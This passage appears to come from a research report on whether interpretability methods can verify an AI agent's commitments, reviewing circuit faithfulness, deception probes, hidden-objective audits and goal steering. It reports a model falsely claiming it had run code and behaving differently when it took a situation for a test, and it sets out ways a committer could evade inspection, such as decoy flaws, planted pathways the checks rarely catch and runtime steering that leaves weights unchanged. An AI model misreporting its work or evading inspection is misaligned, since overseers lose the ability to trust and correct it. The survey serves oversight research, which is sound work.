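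A competition on the same benchmark improved several of the scores by November 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that circuits improved when teams combined several methods or discarded connections whose effects varied between examples. No method was best in every case. One method scored 0.02 on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where others reached 0.01 or 0.02.

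A new method for locating variables raised average accuracy at finding a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 per cent, but did no better at finding the carry in arithmetic. A more flexible method from the same team did about as well. Arad and colleagues caution that such methods, like very flexible probes, can find variables that aren't in the model. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

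### Searching for a planted objective

A circuit for completing sentences is very different from a hidden intention to break a pact. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game closer to the inspector's task, in which teams searched a language model for an objective that the researchers had planted. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the same format to models that deliberately underperform.

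How much such a game can show about interpretability depends on what else the teams can use. A team that can read the training data may find the objective there and use the model's internals only to confirm it. A committer's partner may get only the weights, so the most relevant result for the partner is how often teams succeed with the weights alone.

The auditors in the 2025 game also knew that there was something to find, which made the task easier because a team that had found nothing knew to keep looking. An inspector at the reservoir has to decide when to stop, and may be examining a network with no hidden objective. A game would be a fairer test, and would measure false alarms as well as misses, if some of the models had no planted objective and teams lost points for reporting one.

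### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose an inspector finds the planted mechanism in every one of n test networks. If those networks were a random sample of the bad networks that committers submit, the inspector's miss rate would, with 95 per cent confidence, be at most

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For a single network, this limit is 95 per cent, so success on one network is very weak evidence, even if many teams repeat it. For 86 networks, the size of InterpBench, the limit is about 3.4 per cent. If half of all committers were dishonest, a partner relying on an inspector with that lower limit could accept a possible loss of up to about 29 times its possible gain.

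Planted networks are not a random sample of bad ones, though, so test results on them can be biased in either direction. Compiled programs are cleaner than trained networks, so a tool may succeed on them and fail on a real network. The tiny gradients in InterpBench may have done the reverse, causing tools to fail that would work on a real network. An objective added in a short period of extra training may leave a more obvious trace than one that developed gradually. Researchers who plant mechanisms also want their tests to be informative, whereas a dishonest committer would keep trying its network against the same tools until they found nothing.

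Even a correct answer covers only the mechanism that the inspector found. A dishonest committer could exploit this by giving its network an obvious flaw, such as a tendency to overdraw on public holidays. The inspector would find the flaw and the committer would remove it, but the one-in-ten-million trigger would still be there. Researchers could test for this weakness by planting two mechanisms, one easy to find and one hard, and checking how many inspectors keep looking after finding the easy one.

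## Whether findings on some inputs hold on others

An inspector finds a circuit by running the network on prompts they choose, and even a correct finding may apply only to similar prompts. At the reservoir, most of the available histories describe ordinary days, but the partner is worried about unusual ones.

### How researchers find a circuit

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write prompts that all call for the same behaviour, and a contrasting version of each.
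2. Choose a score, such as how strongly the network prefers "keep" to "break".
3. Ablate or patch each component or connection in turn, and measure how much the average score changes.
4. Keep the parts that matter, then replace the activations everywhere else and check that the score survives.

The prompts limit what this procedure can find, because replacing a component's activation with its average over the prompts removes only the information that varies between them. If every history comes from a wet year, the part of the network that responds to drought has nearly the same activation each time. Replacing that activation with the average changes almost nothing, so the inspector leaves the part out of the circuit. The circuit still passes the final check, because the average is close to the part's activation in a wet year.

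The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts that John is giving the drink to Mary. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, the network's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Each extra point multiplies the odds in favour of the right name by about 2.7. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and scored the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time. The replacement activations were averages over the same templates filled with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name appeared twice.

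They then worked backwards from the output. They first found heads that copy a name to the output, then heads that steer these copying heads away from the wrong name, and finally heads that detect which name has appeared before. The circuit has 26 attention heads. Wang and colleagues described it as a three-step algorithm: find all the names, discard any that appear more than once, and output the one that remains.

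The circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full network's score, but other tests showed that the account was incomplete. When the researchers removed all the main name-copying heads, the score fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full network differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, almost as large as the network's original score.

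### When both names appear twice

The algorithm should fail if both names appear twice, because it would discard both. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Knowing the algorithm made it possible to predict this weakness, but not to explain why GPT-2 still chose the right name more than three-quarters of the time.

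Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 200 prompts of each kind. The table shows the logit differences.

| Prompts | Full network | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary appears once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

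A difference of 2.12 means that Mary gets about 89 per cent of the probability GPT-2 assigns to the two names. The circuit did even better, although the algorithm it supposedly implements should have failed completely.

This happened because of how researchers test circuits. On the original prompts, only John's name was repeated, so the circuit included connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition. The test blocked the connections to those heads from all other words. The circuit couldn't detect that Mary's name was also repeated, so it avoided John and gave the right answer. In the full network, some heads respond about equally to both repetitions, which makes the network less confident.

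Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. GPT-2 reused all 26 heads from the original circuit. The original had 110 connections, and the new circuits had only 10 more when Mary's name appeared twice and 20 more when it appeared three times. They reproduced 77 and 78 per cent of the network's score, respectively. GPT-2 also did better when Mary's name came first, although name order plays no part in the three-step algorithm. This is apparently because one early head attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

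The same components were involved on the new prompts, but the explanation of what they do did not hold. Similarly, an inspector at the reservoir could correctly identify the heads that detect an overdraft by the partner but wrongly predict what the network does when both sides have overdrawn.

### How the ablation affects the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways. They ablated whole components or single connections, replaced the original activations with averages or with activations from another prompt, and did this at every word or only where the circuit required it. Depending on these choices, the score of 87 per cent could rise above 100 per cent or fall below zero. Even with a single method, scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of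 per cent. Large errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel out, making a circuit match the network on average.

Often no single ablation method is correct, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with the Tracr network that computes what fraction of the letters so far are x. Its attention head needs the position of each letter, but the positions are the same for every input. If researchers replace activations with those from another input, the position information survives, so the connection that carries it seems unnecessary. If they use zeros instead, that information is lost and the connection becomes essential.

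*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, deals with this by reporting results for several kinds of ablation. Results also depend on what is left running. Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept all of its components' outgoing connections instead of only the selected ones. A committer that could choose the test after seeing the results could make a poor explanation look good, so the partner should insist on fixing the method beforehand.

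A circuit's worst error can also be much larger than its average error. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared circuits with full networks on a million pairs of prompts, where the second prompt in each pair supplied the replacement activations. The researchers measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For the John and Mary circuit, the average was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that other parts of the network become important in romantic contexts. The data included only eight objects that one person could give another, and the researchers ask what would happen with other objects.

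They also calculated that about 1,050 independent samples are enough for such a test to set a limit on the error that holds for 99 per cent of cases, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit may not hold for the other 1 per cent, which could include the rare trigger a partner is worried about.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before trying to explain them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in strings such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified how the second layer decides which earlier bracket to attend to.

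One method simplified a network by keeping only the few directions along which its activations varied most. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handled unfamiliar arrangements.

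Another simplification made the layer attend to a single bracket at a time. The simplified version matched the original on unfamiliar arrangements but not on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. An inspector could therefore approve an explanation after testing it on one kind of new input, even though it fails on another.

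Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions of these networks agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages, though not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for tasks that need precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. On these tasks, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on other languages.

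A likely reason is that a feature can account for little of the variation in familiar data and still matter on other inputs. In histories from wet years, for example, the water level might vary so little that a simplified model drops it, even though it would determine what the agent does in a drought.

### How often circuits carry over

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in three language models. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

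One task listed objects in boxes and then asked what a particular box contained. In Qwen 2.5, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Faithfulness fell steadily as the positions grew further apart.

Mixing the prompts doesn't necessarily solve this. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using a mixture of box questions and sums. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as that of circuits found on each task separately. But the circuit found on sums alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on sums. The mixed circuit combined parts of two different mechanisms. An inspector who mixed wet and dry years could likewise find one faithful circuit and wrongly conclude that the network follows one rule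 in both. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group.

Other results range from encouraging to alarming:

- *RESCUE* (2026) located circuits that cause reasoning errors, then removed the same circuits while the models answered reworded questions. Accuracy improved in all ten combinations of model and error type, by an average of 15 percentage points in Qwen3 8B and 46 in Llama 3.1 8B.
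- *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that a circuit for matching verbs to their subjects worked on most altered sentences, but not when an adverb came just before the verb.
- *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a circuit from one sentence that had the opposite effect on another. GPT-2 gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one, but with the borrowed circuit the wrong form led by 22 points.

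How useful a circuit is on new inputs may depend on whether the network still uses it there. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. The median model solved 87 per cent of problems written in digits, but only 36 per cent of the same problems in English words and 7 per cent in Italian words. They located the circuit for digits and measured how much each model relied on it for each problem written in words. Answers were almost always wrong when the model hardly used that circuit, and more likely to be right, though still sometimes wrong, when it did.

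In Llama 3.1 8B, this measure predicted correct answers at least as well as probes trained on problems in digits. A simpler measure, how unsure the model was about its next word, did slightly better in English and much better in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues say they are far from formal guarantees of correctness. But an inspector could use the same idea to warn the partner not to rely on a prediction when the network makes a decision without the circuit that the inspector examined.

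### Certified Circuits

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a circuit can also change when researchers slightly change the prompts or settings they use to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against this, using a method that works with any algorithm for finding circuits. The method randomly deletes examples from the dataset, runs the algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if it appears often enough, and as outside the circuit if it is absent often enough. It makes no decision about the remaining components and leaves them out.

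If p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree, the certified decisions stay the same after any

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset. The brackets mean rounding down, and the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. For images, the researchers set p to 0.6 and τ to 0.95, so r was 1. With 50 photographs of crocodiles, for example, replacing any one of them would not change a certified decision. For a task in which GPT-2 compares years, r was 50, but this required deleting 99 per cent of the prompts in each run. The dataset had 100 prompts, so an average run used just one.

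Anani and colleagues also tested the circuits on unfamiliar images. They found circuits for 100 types of object in ResNet-101, an image classifier, and ran each circuit on pictures of its own type. The table shows how often the answers were right at whichever circuit size did best.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
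| Objects in unusual settings, poses or weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs selected because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

These results suggest that the certified circuits better capture what matters for recognising an object. But the test doesn't penalise false positives, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100 per cent.

An inspector who wants to predict the full network also needs a circuit that reproduces the network's mistakes, so high accuracy is the wrong goal. On the photographs that fool classifiers, the network was right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits 94 per cent, so they must have disagreed on at least 87 per cent of the pictures. At the reservoir, a circuit like this could keep the pact in situations where the network would break it. The guarantee does not rule this out, because it covers which components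 the method selects, not what the network does. Proofs over input regions do limit how far a circuit's outputs can differ from its network's, but only close to listed inputs.

### Probes for deception

A probe that detects deception could help a partner even if nobody understood the full decision rule, provided the probe worked outside its training examples. *Rift* (2026) reports encouraging results from probes trained on lies that models told while playing a role and tested on a game in which the models had to make a user believe something false, and vice versa. To compare models with different internal layouts, the study described each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference points. A detector built on Qwen could then detect deception in two other model families. The probes also worked across languages, even with honest prompts padded to the length of the dishonest ones. But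 the models in these tests lied because their prompts called for it, and an agent that breaks a pact for its own advantage may not have the same activations.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that use tools under pressure. The researchers fed records of what Google's Gemini had done into another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to that model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that it would rank a random deceptive example above a random honest one about 98 per cent of the time. This sounds excellent, but the results were much weaker once the researchers limited false alarms:

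| Target | False alarms on neutral turns | Deceptive records detected |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 2% | 56.8% |
| Falsification | 1% | 18.9% |
| Falsification, concealment or equivocation | 2% | 35.9% |

If each decision at the reservoir counted as one turn, an honest agent making a thousand decisions a day would set off about ten false alarms a day at the 1 per cent setting. The probe would still miss about four out of five records of falsification like those in the test. The probes also read GLM's activations rather than Gemini's, so they could detect only what was apparent from the record. An inspector with the committer's weights could probe the network that made the decisions, which might reveal more.

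### Situations that are hard to put in a prompt

The partner most needs to know what the committer will do when the stakes are high or when it could overdraw without anyone noticing. These situations are rare, so ordinary records contain few examples. Suppose one decision in a thousand gives the committer a chance to drain the reservoir. The partner would lose 10,000 if it did, and 1 from a breach on any other decision. The rare decisions account for 91 per cent of the possible loss but only 0.1 per cent of the inspector's average score. The inspector should therefore test them separately or weight each prompt by how much the partner would lose from a breach.

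The inspector also has to invent most of these prompts. Because the network is a fixed function, it would respond to an exact copy of a real opportunity's input as it would to the real one. If the inspector could write that input, they could run the network on it and see what it does. But a real chance to overdraw unseen might come after years of messages, with a broken gauge and a partner who has stopped checking the ledger. An invented version may leave out a detail that the network responds to, or include one that appears only in tests. A network that behaves well when a history looks like a test could then pass every time, and the circuit that the inspector found might not be the one it uses when the opportunity is real.

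The inspector could find a circuit on small temptations, then gradually increase the amount at stake or reduce the chance of detection, and check whether the circuit's faithfulness falls, as it did for the objects in boxes. A steady decline would be a warning, while a constant score would be reassuring only for the range tested, since the network could switch to another rule at a higher stake.

The partner could also limit the pact to conditions that the inspector has tested. For example, the pact could cap each withdrawal and lapse if the water fell below the lowest level in the test histories. The partner would then rely less on untested predictions, but it would have no pact in a severe drought, when it might need one most.

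## Finding and changing goals inside trained agents

An inspector who knew what an agent was trying to achieve could predict its choices in situations that nobody had thought to test. Most of the circuits described so far complete sentences or do sums. But researchers have also studied agents, and in a few of them they have found activations that work something like a goal or a plan. Editing those activations changed what the agents did. This is the closest researchers have come to reading from a network's internals what it is committed to doing.

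### An agent that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters. Another team had trained it on 100,000 mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese that was always within the 5-by-5 area at the top right. Going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner would both have worked well in training.

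When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split at a fork, and the agent reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them. They could predict with 82 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese also seemed to matter, even though the agent has to go around walls.

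About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, whose squares correspond to areas of the maze. The researchers looked at these channels and found eleven that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in those eleven with activations from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move still changed in 11 per cent, so the channels must also carry other information.

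Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to draw the agent to a chosen part of the maze. The researchers measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the direct path to a square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. An agent with a score of 0.695 on a 20-step path would complete it without a wrong move less than once in a thousand attempts, though it could recover from some wrong moves. The edits worked less well for squares farther from the route to the top-right corner. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that the researchers didn't find.

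They also tried steering the agent with the difference between its activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In most of the mazes they examined, subtracting it had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, so the edit may have stopped the agent from seeing the cheese without changing what it would do if it saw the cheese. Similarly, an edit that stops an agent from retaliating at the reservoir might only hide the partner's overdraft from it.

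### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. The researchers trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the readings form a plan. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they improved if the agent had to stand still for five moves before starting.

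To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random vectors for comparison.

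| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly work, but meaningless edits also rerouted the agent in up to a third of the levels. A success rate is hard to interpret without comparing it to the rate for meaningless edits.

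Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how another network of the same design builds its plans. Of its 96 channels, 59 represent future movement. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

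The weights between the channels extend the plan one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Weaker connections let the path turn. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network applies the same weights at every square, so this explanation isn't tied to particular levels. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks. This is much better evidence about unfamiliar situations than a circuit tested only on similar prompts.

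Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent choose a different move by editing its activations. They succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time with the box channels and 82.5 per cent with earlier probes for box movement, which had given some weight to channels merely correlated with the plan. The highest rate, 99.7 per cent, came from channels that pass the next move to the output. But those edits reveal the least about the agent's goal, because changing the last step can force any move, whatever the agent was planning.

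The explanation is still partial. The researchers couldn't label 21 of the channels, and the agent's preference for short routes isn't stored in any channel, so an inspector looking for it there would have found nothing. The agent tends to take short routes because it usually follows whichever path first connects a box with a target, and short paths connect sooner. Using this, the researchers got it to take the longer of two routes. An agent might likewise keep a pact only because one computation usually finishes before another, and break it when the timing changes.

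### Cooperation and generosity in language models

Three studies from 2026 looked for social dispositions in language models playing economic games. They used open-weight models from 2024, which are much weaker than current ones.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. When asked only for an action, three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round, while Llama 3 8B almost always defected. In Llama 3 8B, they found a direction in the residual stream that controlled the choice. They set the activation's component along this direction to twenty different values, in one layer and at one word position. Across these values, the probability of cooperation rose steadily from 0 to 92.5 per cent.

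The effect on cooperation depends on the wording of the game. When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the larger models' cooperation fell from 100 per cent to between 36 and 52 per cent. In six randomly generated dilemmas with the same neutral names, it was between 0 and 39 per cent. A partner that tested an agent on a game about "cooperating" might therefore learn little about how the agent would treat a pact about litres of water.

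What an inspector finds also depends on which layer they read. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos decoded each layer of Llama 3 8B as if it were the last. The second-to-last layer gave cooperation a probability of 95 per cent, but the final layer reduced this to 39 per cent. They argue that the size of this final correction tracks how three models behave when they reason step by step, but their own results contradict this. Llama 3 70B had the highest final probability of cooperation, 82 per cent, yet almost always defected when it reasoned.

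They also repeated the search for the direction with three new sets of prompts. The three new directions nearly coincided with one another but were almost at right angles to the original, and fixing the component along them had little effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even a vector that works isn't unique, because adding anything that has no effect on the later layers gives a different vector with the same effect, at least to a first approximation.

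Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to divide 100 units of money with a stranger. On average, it gave away 49.1 units when prompted to be generous and 22.1 when prompted to be selfish. They found the 2,048 SAE features that differed most between the two prompts, and picked out 328 that were relatively more active on tasks requiring several steps of reasoning. Setting these 328 features to their "selfish" values under the generous prompt reduced the average gift by 10.3 units, about 38 per cent of the gap between the two prompts. The same edit to a random set of unclassified candidate features reduced it by 0.6.

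They then built a steering vector from this game and applied it to others. In a game about trusting another player with money, the model invested 16.4 per cent of its funds without steering, 43.2 per cent when steered towards generosity and 2.8 per cent when steered away from it. The vector also had the expected effects in bargaining and public-goods games, but hardly changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same machinery across the games, but it doesn't show that this machinery determines every choice, since the 328 features accounted for less than half of the gap even in the original game.

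Steering can also change what an agent writes more than what it does. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built vectors for altruism and forgiveness from Qwen 2.5 7B's written answers to moral dilemmas. The altruism vector increased the average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Steering away from altruism had little effect, except that strong steering increased the gifts. The forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving to an AI judge, but made its choices less forgiving in several games. After a betrayal, for instance, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent the other player only about $30.

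Another vector changed how generous the model expected others to be. An agent could therefore remain willing to cooperate but still break a pact because it had come to expect others to break it.

### Influence and sole control

When an edit changes a choice, it is tempting to conclude that the edited representation is the decision rule. But a representation can be related to a choice in three ways:

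- It *can influence* the choice if some edit to it changes the action in some situation.
- It *normally influences* the choice if its ordinary variation changes the action in ordinary situations.
- It *alone determines* the choice if any two situations that give it the same value lead to the same action, whatever else differs.

One successful edit proves the first claim, and a good sample of situations supports the second. The third claim covers every situation, so one counterexample refutes it and no number of successful edits can prove it. A partner who wants to rely on one representation as the decision rule needs the third claim to be true.

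Suppose the network at the reservoir has three activations. Both h₁ and h₃ are 1 if the partner overdrew and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the network uses h₁. The activation h₂ is max(0, s − 1), where s is the severity of the drought and s = 1 matches the worst drought on record, so h₂ has been 0 in every situation so far. The network breaks the pact if h₃ + 2h₂ is more than 0.5.

| Situation or edit | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₃ + 2h₂ | Action |
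|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner kept its quota | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keep |
| Partner overdrew | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Break |
| Partner kept its quota; inspector sets h₃ to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Break |
| Partner kept its quota; inspector edits h₁ and h₂ together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Break |
| Partner kept its quota; record drought (s = 1.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Break |

In the fourth row, the inspector has copied the component along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ from the second row into the first. This flips the action by activating h₂, a pathway that has never been active, while h₁ has no effect on the action. An inspector who saw only the flip might wrongly conclude that the network uses this direction to represent the overdraft. Copying both activations in full would have changed nothing, because h₂ is 0 in both rows. The example is adapted from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023),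 which also found such a direction in GPT-2 on the sentences about John and Mary. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), editing that direction reduced the network's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while replacing the activations of the whole MLP that contained it changed the preference by only 8 per cent. Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

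A more careful inspector would find h₃. In every ordinary situation, changing h₃ changes the action as expected, so the inspector could report a 100 per cent success rate. But h₃ isn't the only thing that controls the action, and in a record drought the network breaks the pact with an honest partner.

Ordinary steering can activate silent pathways too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which steering flips a decision by activating a neuron that no ordinary input activates. The paper also shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. An edit may also seem harmless in one context but change the network's behaviour in another, and testing every context is infeasible.

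In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often interventions go wrong in this way. They planted pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts in four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They then used distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap, to find what makes a model choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful swaps worked mainly through those pathways. The method had found an easier way to change the answer than the one the model normally uses. On a task about matching verbs to subjects, where the model's own signal was stronger, the share was at most about 7 per cent in GPT-2 but as much as 76 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B.

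In unmodified models, standard interventions almost never showed signs of relying on such pathways. But the check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, and at most 2.6 per cent when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The result for unmodified models is therefore only partly reassuring, because a committer that knew about the check could plant the kind of pathway it rarely catches.

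An edit that activates a silent pathway is a mistake when a researcher is explaining ordinary behaviour, but it may be a warning to a partner. The inspector could hold h₃ at 0, push the other activations to unusual values and look for a breach. In the example, this would reveal h₂. The inspector would then have to check whether any real situation can produce those values, as a severe enough drought does in the example. Finding no breach would not prove that h₃ has sole control.

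### Goals that can change after inspection

If a goal is easy to steer, it is also easy to alter after the inspection. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output has the same effect as changing the constants the layer already adds, so a committer could redirect its agent by editing a few numbers. A hash of the weights would reveal that edit, but the committer could instead add the vector in the software that runs the network, leaving the weights unchanged. The partner would therefore need proof that the inspected network, without additions, produced each action.

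The partner could instead ask the committer to steer the agent permanently towards cooperation. At the highest steering setting that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tried with Llama 3 8B, the model still had a 7.5 per cent chance of defecting. If each decision were independent, it would have a 54 per cent chance of defecting at least once in ten decisions.

Other parties may be able to steer an agent just by writing to it. Sun and Zhang found that prompts encouraging altruism moved Qwen's activations along the altruism vector. A partner given the weights for inspection could use them to find the wording with the strongest effect, then use that wording to win better terms. A goal spread over many redundant channels may be harder to redirect with a single edit, but it is also harder for an inspector to find in full, as with the maze agent.

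Altering one agent can also change how others behave. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's tests, the larger models cooperated in every round when they played each other and answered without reasoning first. When any of them played Llama 3 8B, both sides defected in nearly every round.

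## What inspection has shown about released language models

Developers are better placed to inspect a language model than the partner at the reservoir would be. They have the weights, the training data and saved versions from throughout training, and they usually want to find faults before customers do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed accounts of such inspections. It describes its tests of each new model in a document called a system card, and recent cards include findings from the model's activations.

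### Turning activations into sentences

For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic used a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model under inspection learns to turn an activation into a short text, and a second copy learns to turn the text back into the activation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. An inspector can then read the text instead of guessing what a dictionary entry represents.

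This training doesn't explicitly reward the text for being true. A few accurate words might be enough for a good reconstruction, even if the rest were made up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt. In an audit of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model apparently took a situation for a test without mentioning it.

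Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a search for places where the model's activations differed from what it wrote. In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The text decoded from its activations at that point included "never actually ran it in the session". In another transcript, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it, and handled this well. The decoded text described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned a test.

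The claim about the game was clearly false even without the decoded text, since the model had no tools for running code. The decoded text is evidence that the model's activations contained this fact, which would make the claim an invention rather than a mistake.

Anthropic sorted its findings into ten patterns and concluded that none indicated significant misalignment. But the search covered only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and the activations came from an early version of the model, not the released one. Anthropic also reported no steering tests of these readings, so the evidence is correlational.

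Starting from flagged transcripts limits how much such a search can find. If monitoring flags 60 per cent of the transcripts that contain a serious problem, and the search identifies the problem in 90 per cent of those, together they find 54 per cent. A perfect search would raise this only to 60 per cent, because monitoring would not have flagged problems that looked like ordinary conduct.

### Good behaviour during tests

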